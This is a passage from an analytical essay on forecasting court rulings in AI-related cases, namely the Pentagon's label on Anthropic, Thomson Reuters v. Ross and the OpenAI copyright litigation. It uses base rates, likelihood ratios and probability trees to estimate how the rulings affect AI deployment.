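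Lee and colleagues had expected the court's third question to matter most, because they thought the label would be hard to sustain if Anthropic could not alter Claude after delivery. But the judges had asked about changes "before or after" delivery, and the majority considered restrictions trained in beforehand enough to sustain the label. Lin had considered a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously.

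Both cases included a free speech claim, but the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. A forecast of the D.C. ruling based on the California one would therefore have been wrong even on this shared claim.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

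The copyright appeal had fewer dramatic signals. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a competing search engine. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions in them.

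In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily serving as the trial judge, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The dispute reached the Third Circuit after both sides asked him to send that court two questions before the case finished: whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and whether Ross's use was fair.

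**The base rate** of about 13% for private civil appeals was probably too low here. For an early appeal of this type, the trial judge must find substantial ground for disagreement about the law, and the appeals court must agree to take the case. Hopeless routine appeals rarely pass both steps. A starting chance of 25% is a reasonable guess, though no measured rate supports it.

**A stay** could reveal little because Bibas had granted only partial summary judgment, which left no final money award to fight over during the appeal.

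**The panel** had two Democratic appointees, Felipe Restrepo and Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, and one Republican appointee, Emil Bove. Cohen's findings on disputes between apparent equals and on Republican-appointed trial judges, such as Bibas, both pointed slightly towards reversal. But they came from broad groups of cases, and a forecaster should have counted them together, using a single ratio of at most 1.1.

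**Outside briefs** came from both sides of the broader dispute over AI and copyright. As in *In re OpenAI*, most filers had predictable interests, so the number of briefs warranted a ratio of about 1.

The argument took place on June 11. Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* reported that the judges avoided futuristic hypotheticals and asked what Ross had copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original. The report's summary does not identify a likely winner, but these questions were bad for Ross because it had advertised its product in direct comparison with Westlaw, and its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute. Ross's best hope was for the judges to see the case as being about the future of legal AI. A forecaster could reasonably have given the questions a ratio of 0.7 for reversal.

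**The government's view** reached the judges late and through Ross. In September, when the judges had already had three months since the argument to work on their opinion, Ross pointed them to a Justice Department statement about AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's fair-use defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. A statement that a party picks because it helps its case is much weaker evidence than a brief in which the government says who should win.

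With these ratios, the chance of reversal falls from 25% to about 20%. If the forecaster had treated the department's statement like a solicitor general's brief at the Supreme Court and doubled the odds, the forecast would have been 34%.

The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29. Montgomery-Reeves called the appeal "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the headnotes were original and Ross's use was not fair. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized both holdings. The questions in June were a good guide to the court's approach, since the opinion relied on Ross's similar purpose and its wish to compete. Contrary to the weak party signal, a panel with a Democratic majority upheld a Republican appointee's decision.

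### What helped and what misled

The table compares the signals in the two appeals.

| Signal | Anthropic: label upheld | Ross: lower court affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Helped | Helped |
| Ruling under another statute | Misled | None considered |
| Stay | No information about the winner | Little to suspend |
| Judges' parties | Helped with the result but missed the dissent | Misled slightly |
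| Outside briefs | Misled if counted | No information |
| Questions at argument | Helped with the votes and the grounds | Helped mainly with the grounds |
| Government's view | Already in the base rate, as it was a party | Misled if treated as a government brief |
| Time since argument | No information | No information |

The waits for a ruling were ordinary. The D.C. Circuit ruled 4.2 months after argument, compared with its median of 5.7 months for agency orders, and requested extra briefs during that time. The Third Circuit took 3.6 months, compared with a national median of 3.0 months for civil cases.

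Two appeals are too few to validate a method, especially when they were chosen because they were prominent and finished. Both ended the way most appeals do, so always predicting no change would have been right both times. In Anthropic's case, forecasting the base rate of 15% gives a Brier score of 0.02, so the signals could barely improve on it.

Hindsight also affected the ratios. Nobody has measured how well these signals predict rulings in the D.C. Circuit or the Third Circuit, and it is easy to choose plausible numbers that lead to a known result. If Anthropic had won, the same record would have explained the win convincingly: a judge had already found the government's conduct probably unlawful, the appeals court had called the challenges substantial, former military leaders had filed in support, and a Republican appointee had condemned the label from the bench.

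### Keeping a dated forecast log

A forecaster can avoid hindsight bias by writing the forecast in a log before the ruling. Each entry should have a date and enough detail for someone else to check it. The illustrative forecast below concerns Anthropic's petition for rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 5, 2026 |
| Question | Will the full court agree to rehear the case by June 30, 2027? |
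| If the case ends first | Counts as "no", including a settlement or withdrawal of the label |
| Starting rate | 1%, based on all cases |
| Evidence for | Henderson's dissent; Morse's three earlier cases in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive |
| Evidence against | Full courts often leave rulings alone even when many of their judges disagree |
| Forecast | 20% |
| Implied combined ratio | 25 |
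| Next review | Any order on the petition, or January 15, 2027 |

The implied ratio is a good way to test the forecast. Going from 1% to 20% requires evidence about 25 times more common before a rehearing than before a refusal, and a dissent and three past cases are probably weaker evidence than that. A better starting class might be split decisions on nationally important questions. If the full court reheard 5% of those, the implied ratio would be a more believable 4.75. Writing down the class helps the forecaster see that most of the disagreement is about the starting probability.

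The log should list each signal with its source and ratio, and mark which signals come from the same judges. A forecaster who changes an estimate should add a new entry and leave the old one untouched. Saving copies of the sources also helps, since web pages can change.

The forecaster should also choose cases by a rule, such as including every federal appeal in which an AI developer is a party and the court has scheduled argument. Otherwise the log will mostly contain cases that already seemed easy or became famous. When a case ends, the forecaster should score every entry, including the early ones, and compare the scores with those of a forecast that used only the base rate on the same dates.

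With a long enough log, a forecaster could replace invented ratios with measured ones. Suppose that after 40 resolved appeals, most of the panel had pressed the appellant hard in 18 of 30 affirmances and 2 of 10 reversals. The ratio for affirmance would be 3. It would fall to 2 if there had been hard questioning in 3 of the 10 reversals, and rise to 6 if there had been hard questioning in only 1, so even 40 appeals would give only a rough figure.

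## From a predicted ruling to a deployment forecast

After a court rules, several more steps must happen before the ruling changes which AI systems companies build, sell or use, and a forecaster needs a probability for each step. Thomson Reuters won its appeal against Ross in September 2026, but no product left the market, because Ross had closed in early 2021. Anthropic had lost its appeal four days earlier, and the Pentagon kept excluding Claude, as it had since March.

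### The steps after a ruling

For a court to take a product off the market, all of the following have to happen:

1. The court rules before the parties settle and before the forecast's deadline.
2. The developer loses.
3. The holding is broad enough to cover the product. A ruling about pirated books, for example, may not affect a model trained on purchased ones.
4. The court orders the developer to stop doing something, instead of only awarding money.
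5. No court stays that order during the appeal.

The chance of a restriction is the product of the five probabilities:

P(restriction) = P(ruling in time) × P(loss) × P(holding covers the product) × P(restricting order) × P(no stay).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying them does not count any evidence twice. If all five were 50%, the chance of a restriction would be about 3%.

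A stay can determine what users notice. In July 2000, a judge ordered the music-sharing service Napster to stop its users from trading copyrighted songs. The Ninth Circuit stayed the order two days later, and Napster kept running for almost seven months before the same court upheld most of the ruling.

The size of the effect then depends on how long the restriction lasts and how others respond. A company might buy licenses, retrain a model without the disputed data or switch off one feature. Legislatures can also change the result. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in sheet music, and a year later Congress entitled composers to two cents a roll.

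A forecaster should compare what would happen after a win with what would happen after a loss. Comparing the days before and after the ruling can hide its effect, as the Anthropic case shows.

### Claude after the D.C. Circuit ruling

The September 25 ruling changed little that day because the label was already in force. The main effects had come in March. According to the case summary for the D.C. Circuit petition, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

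The combined effect of the D.C. ruling and Judge Lin's August judgment in California is narrower than the word "blacklist" suggests.

| Setting | Claude permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | No | The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 label |
| Contractors' work for the Pentagon | No | Same label |
| Contractors' other business | Yes | Lin blocked Hegseth's wider ban |
| Civilian agencies | Yes | Lin blocked the president's order |

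MeriTalk described the same division after the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April. The two permissions are less secure than the two bans because the government will probably appeal Lin's judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The permissions also don't require any agency to buy Claude.

The holding may matter more to other vendors than the result. Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk partly as a danger that someone will "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read this definition as requiring no bad motive, so the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Henderson objected that this reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA,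 a technology trade group, had filed a brief for Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable. Any AI developer that builds usage limits into its models now negotiates with the Pentagon from a weaker position.

Companies may also do more than a ruling requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may legally use Claude for its commercial customers, but keeping that work separate from its Pentagon work costs money, and a mistake could lose it a contract. A forecast based only on the legal limits would therefore overestimate how much contractors use Claude. Anthropic claims that it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the label, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*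 (2026).

Anthropic's pending petition for rehearing could still end the label. If the chance of rehearing is 20%, as in the sample forecast log, and the full court would then have a 70% chance of striking down the label, Anthropic has a 14% chance of winning this way. But the Pentagon has already moved most of its work to other suppliers, and Lin accepted that it could choose its own suppliers. If Claude had a 25% chance of returning to Pentagon systems within a year of a win, the chance of it returning through a rehearing would be 3.5%. Contractors could react faster because they would only need the legal risk to disappear.

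### The Third Circuit ruling and generative AI

The *Ross* decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners may try to sue there.

It is unclear how far the ruling extends to chatbots. The court "went out of its way" to distinguish the case from one about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. Ross's tool answered legal questions by finding passages in court opinions, while a generative model writes new text. Judge Bibas had drawn the same distinction in his 2025 decision. Sag (2025) argued in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Bibas had not explained why the difference mattered and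 had ignored comparable cases, such as those about plagiarism detectors.

The difference could help either side. A developer can argue that a model that writes new text serves a more original purpose than a search tool. A publisher can reply that the new text competes with its articles. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the panel thought Ross's use was only minimally "transformative" (the legal term for a use with a new purpose or character) because the training data directly powered a rival product. That reasoning could apply to a chatbot that answers questions about the news, but it fits less well when the chatbot is writing software.

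Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Faisal reports that the court refused on December 2, 2026 and that Ross will go to the Supreme Court. Ross has until March 2, 2027 (90 days) to file, unless a justice extends the deadline.

The Supreme Court may prefer to wait, because the justices often turn down cases that are unfinished in the lower courts and may want one about generative AI. If we assume, for illustration, a 10% chance that they take the case and a 70% chance that they then reverse, the overall chance of reversal is 7%. A reversal would not bring back Ross's product, so nearly all of its effect on deployment would come through other cases.

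### *In re OpenAI*: claims and motions

The most important of those cases is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued both companies that December. Hendrix notes that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Stein's court in April 2025. Stein handles everything up to trial, but cases that began in other districts normally return to those districts for trial, which could add months.

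Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that the news companies want damages for each article. OpenAI's page about the lawsuit lists two 2026 orders that narrowed the claims, but OpenAI is the defendant and has a strong incentive to publicize rulings in its favor.

Stein could grant summary judgment to either side, or find that important facts are in dispute and send the fair use question to trial. A headline such as "OpenAI fails to end copyright case" would therefore not mean that OpenAI had lost on fair use. Stein might also rule differently on different uses. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation's brief argues that training was probably lawful but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

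Nobody knows when Judge Stein will rule. Federal judges must publicly report motions that have been pending for more than six months, counting from 30 days after filing. Motions filed in September 2026 would first appear in the report for the period ending September 30, 2027, so Stein has a mild incentive to rule before then. An appeal to the Second Circuit would probably take well over a year more.

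The federal government supports OpenAI, and Rijo lists the government among the 20 filers that OpenAI quoted on October 30. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 in OpenAI's favor is enough for a Justice Department filing in a trial court, and it would lower a 45% chance of an OpenAI loss to about 41%. The brief could also matter at the remedy stage, when a judge has to consider the public interest before restricting a product.

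### *Kadrey* and *Ross* as persuasive authority

Stein does not have to follow *Kadrey v. Meta* or *Ross*. Both are persuasive authority, meaning a judge may follow them if their reasoning seems sound. *Ross* has more weight because it comes from an appeals court, but the facts in *Kadrey* are closer to those before Stein.

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Meta in June 2025, but only because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm. He treated the training as highly transformative and considered three kinds of harm:

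- The models might reproduce the books. Experts could not make Llama produce more than 50 words from any of them, so this argument failed.
- The authors might lose license fees for AI training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because they would be entitled to fees only if the training was unlawful in the first place.
- AI-generated books might flood the market. Chhabria thought this argument could often win, but the authors had barely made it.

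Judge Chhabria also wrote in *Kadrey* that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, so the ruling is only a partial win for developers. It favors OpenAI on license fees, but it favors the plaintiffs on market dilution if they have better evidence than Meta's opponents did.

Both sides are trying to limit the parts of the case law that hurt them. The Copyright Alliance argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Kadrey*. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) calls market dilution a "speculative" collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address. He accepts that a narrower version, in which a model's output indirectly replaces particular works, may count in some cases.

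The Second Circuit's precedents, which bind Stein, support both sides. In 2015 that court held Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable. But in 1994 it ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had copied journal articles, partly because publishers had a workable way to sell licenses. The Texaco ruling makes the argument about license fees stronger in New York than it was in Chhabria's court. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation also helps the plaintiffs, because it gave less protection to a use that serves the same commercial purpose as the original.

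### A probability tree for OpenAI's models

The following tree estimates the chance that a court restricts OpenAI's generative models because of how the company trained them. All inputs are illustrative, and the tree at first assumes that the parties do not settle.

Suppose Stein has a 35% chance of ruling for OpenAI on training, a 25% chance of ruling for the plaintiffs and a 40% chance of sending the question to trial. If OpenAI loses half the time at trial, its overall chance of losing is

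0.25 + (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.45.

A loss would not automatically lead to a ban. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the winner of a patent case must still show that money is not enough and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The Second Circuit has applied the same approach to copyright. In its complaint, the Times asked for the destruction of models that contain its articles, but a judge would probably hesitate to order that when so many innocent people use the service. A 20% estimate for a restricting order, given a loss, also covers orders milder than destruction.

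OpenAI would ask for a stay. It could show serious harm from withdrawing a product, and the legal question is new, so a 60% chance of a stay is reasonable. That leaves a 40% chance of no stay. The chance of an immediate restriction is therefore

0.45 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

Expected delay is the sum, over all branches, of each branch's probability multiplied by its delay. The delays in the table are also invented.

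| Branch | Calculation | Probability | Delay to products | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wins | 1 − 0.45 | 55% | None | 0 |
| Loses, pays or buys licenses | 0.45 × 0.80 | 36% | 1 month | 0.36 months |
| Restricting order, stayed | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.60 | 5.4% | 3 months on average | 0.16 months |
| Restricting order, not stayed | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.40 | 3.6% | 12 months | 0.43 months |
| Total | | 100% | | 0.95 months |

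An expected delay of about one month poorly describes what will happen, because there is a 91% chance of a month or less and a small chance of a year. A forecaster should publish each outcome and its probability along with the average.

A settlement would prevent the order. If the parties have a 50% chance of settling first, the chance of an immediate restriction falls to 1.8%.

A single feature needs its own probability tree. For ChatGPT's practice of fetching articles and reusing them in answers, a forecaster might use a 55% chance that OpenAI loses, a 35% chance that a loss leads to a restricting order, and a 60% chance that the order is not stayed. That gives about a 12% chance that a restriction takes effect, three times the figure for the models, but OpenAI could comply by changing how the feature works.

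### Damages and license fees

Money belongs in a separate branch because a company can pay and keep its product on the market. The expected cost is

P(loss) × (damages + license fees) + expected delay × cost per month of delay.

If a loss meant $3 billion in damages and $2 billion in future license fees, and each month of delay cost $1 billion, the expected cost would be $2.25 billion in payments and $0.95 billion from delay. Payments would make up about 70% of the total, even though a ban is the more dramatic outcome.

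The damages figure is the least certain part. Copyright law sets awards per work, but it counts a compilation as one work. The Second Circuit has applied this rule to the songs on an album, while allowing separate awards for songs that the label also released individually. Publishers can argue that they post each article separately online. If Stein instead counted each newspaper issue as one work, and each issue contained 100 articles, the number of works would fall by 99%.

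| Works counted | At $750 each | At $3,000 each, as in *Bartz* | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $32.4 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| 108,000 | $81 million | $324 million | $16.2 billion |

How the court counts works changes the damages by a factor of 100, while raising the chance of loss from 30% to 60% only doubles the expected cost. A forecaster estimating that cost should therefore read the arguments about counting works before refining the forecast of who wins.

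Future license fees are also hard to estimate, because the briefs conflict on whether a licensing market exists. Sag argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible and that some existing deals only buy access or avoid a lawsuit. If Sag is right, a developer that lost would have to pay for licenses and also train on less material, which would weaken its models.

### The most important input

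In a chain of multiplied probabilities, doubling any input doubles the result. The input with the widest plausible range, measured as the ratio of its highest to its lowest value, therefore matters most.

| Input | Plausible range | Chance of immediate restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loses | 30% to 60% | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Restricting order, given a loss | 5% to 40% | 0.9% to 7.2% |
| No stay, given the order | 20% to 70% | 1.8% to 6.3% |

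The remedy matters most here, but almost all research on forecasting courts is about who wins. A forecaster who spends weeks revising the estimated chance of loss from 45% to 50% changes the final forecast by only 0.4 percentage points.

The grounds of a ruling also affect the remedy. If the plaintiffs win because they lost license fees, they have shown that the use has a market price, which makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that money is enough. Market dilution is harder to price and could affect authors who never sued, so it is a stronger basis for an order restricting OpenAI's products. Suppose 60% of the plaintiffs' possible wins rest on license fees and 40% on dilution, and the chance of such an order is 10% after a license-fee win and 35% after a dilution win. The weighted average is 20%, the figure used in the tree. The license-fee argument might therefore give publishers their best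 chance of winning but be less likely to restrict OpenAI's products.

### When to update

Some events should change the restriction forecast much more than others. The figures below follow from the same illustrative inputs.

| Event | Chance of immediate restriction afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 3.6% |
| Stein rules for OpenAI on training | Near zero, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Stein sends training to trial | 4% |
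| Stein rules for the plaintiffs, grounds not yet known | 8% |
| The same, because of lost license fees | 4% |
| The same, because of market dilution | 14% |
| A court issues a restricting order | 40% |

A decision to hold a trial would get a lot of attention, possibly much more than the plaintiffs' proposed remedy, but it should barely change the deployment forecast. The remedy could matter more, because an order restricting deployment is much less likely if the plaintiffs ask only for damages and a share of future revenue.

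The forecaster should also revise the forecast if the Supreme Court agrees to hear *Ross*. Stein might then wait for the justices to rule, which would delay any restriction even if it made a loss more likely. By the time a final order arrives, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the parties argued about. Whether the order covers the newer models would depend on its wording and their training data.

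### When to hedge

A company that depends on one AI model can protect itself instead of improving its forecast. Hedging pays if

cost of the hedge < probability of the restriction × the loss the hedge prevents.

Suppose a software company would lose $10 million if OpenAI's models became unavailable, and keeping a second supplier ready would prevent the whole loss. The plausible probabilities of losing access run from about 0.9% to 7.2%. If the second supplier costs $50,000, it is worth having at any probability above 0.5%, so more research into the case wouldn't change the decision. If it costs $1 million, it is worth having only above 10%, so the company should accept the risk.

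Research is useful only in between. At $300,000 the break-even probability is 3%, inside the plausible range. If the true probability was equally likely to be 0.9% or 6.3%, hedging regardless would cost $300,000. A company that knew which one was right would hedge only in the riskier case, and its average cost would be $195,000:

0.5 × $90,000 + 0.5 × $300,000 = $195,000.

Perfect information would thus be worth $105,000, and a real legal opinion much less.

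Defense contractors face an easier decision. The ban on using Claude in Pentagon work is already in force, so they are mostly unsure whether it will spread or end. A contractor can keep Claude out of its Pentagon systems but still use it elsewhere, so the company can respond to either outcome.

### Correlated cases

A second supplier is a weaker hedge if the same ruling could affect both. When two developers each face a 3.6% chance of restriction, the chance that both lose their models is 0.13% if the cases are independent. If the cases always end the same way, it is 3.6%, the same as with one supplier.

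Copyright cases are strongly linked because a Second Circuit or Supreme Court ruling on training would apply to many developers. A model trained on licensed data would be a better hedge. The Pentagon's label, by contrast, applies only to Anthropic, so a rival's model protects a contractor well for now. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law weakens that protection if the rival also enforces limits on military use.

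Correlation has the opposite effect on the chance that at least one major developer will face a restriction. If five developers each have a 3.6% chance, the combined chance is 17% if their cases are independent but only 3.6% if the cases always have the same outcome. A forecaster should first estimate the probability of the shared appellate ruling, then each company's chance of a restriction given that ruling.

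### Accounting rules and company disclosures

Company accounts reveal little inside information about a lawsuit because accounting rules require only limited disclosure. Under the American standard, ASC 450-20, a company must record a loss when it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is only "reasonably possible", the company describes the case in a note, with an estimate of the possible loss or a statement that it can't make one. If the chance of a loss is remote, the company usually doesn't have to disclose anything.

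The standard defines "probable" as likely to occur, which accountants often take to mean at least about 70%. A company with a 45% chance of losing $3 billion has an expected loss of $1.35 billion but would record nothing. International standards set a lower threshold, more likely than not, so the company would still record nothing at 45% but would have to record a loss at 55%.

When a loss is probable but a company can only estimate a range, and no amount in the range is a better estimate than any other, American accounting rules require the company to record the minimum. For a range of $324 million to $32.4 billion, it would record $324 million. The recorded amount is therefore often the lowest estimate of the loss rather than the most likely one.

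If a company has not recorded a loss for a lawsuit, that is weak evidence that it expects to win. It may think a loss is likely but be unable to estimate the amount, and its lawyers will not want to help the other side by publishing a number. A newly recorded loss is a much stronger signal and often means that a settlement is close, though the negotiations may already be public by then.

Anthropic published its plans for a stock market listing in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the filing's risk factors cover the dispute with the Pentagon, the chief executive's reputation and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company lists such risks partly to protect itself from later claims by investors that it hid them. A forecaster should give a risk's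 presence in the filing a likelihood ratio of about 1, because it is not evidence of how probable the risk is.

The financial figures are more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so the whole $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement is about 1% of it. Anthropic made a $450 million payment on August 19, 2026, and the next is due by September 25, 2027, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A payment of that size would not force a company with Anthropic's resources to withdraw a model.

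OpenAI has disclosed less. AllMind quotes OpenAI's June 8 statement that it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and had not decided on timing. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to publish the S-1 before selling shares. Forecasters could then check the note on *In re OpenAI* for any recorded loss or estimated range.

### Whether lawsuits slow deployment

The strongest objection to forecasting deployment from court rulings is that litigation rarely stops a technology. Authors sued Google over its book scanning in 2005, and by the time Google won in the Second Circuit ten years later, it had scanned more than 20 million books. OpenAI has kept ChatGPT on the market and continued to release new models in the three years since the Authors Guild sued. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the order against Perplexity's shopping tool did not survive appeal.

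The exceptions are mostly smaller companies whose only product was the one in dispute, so they could not remove it and stay in business. Napster shut down its service in July 2001, after the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the case against it. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television without paying the broadcasters, suspended its service three days after losing at the Supreme Court in June 2014.

Ross shut down before any ruling on the merits. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and by December Ross had announced that it would close, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. The trial court did not reject Ross's fair-use defense until 2025. A forecaster who waited for that ruling would have missed the shutdown, which was the only effect the case had on Ross's product.

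These are famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often lawsuits stop products. They do suggest that whether a lawsuit stops a product depends more on the defendant than on the strength of the claim. For OpenAI, the record supports a low probability of a restricting order, such as the 20% in the tree. For a startup with one product and little cash, it is more useful to forecast whether the company can keep raising money during the case, which may become clear years before a judge rules.
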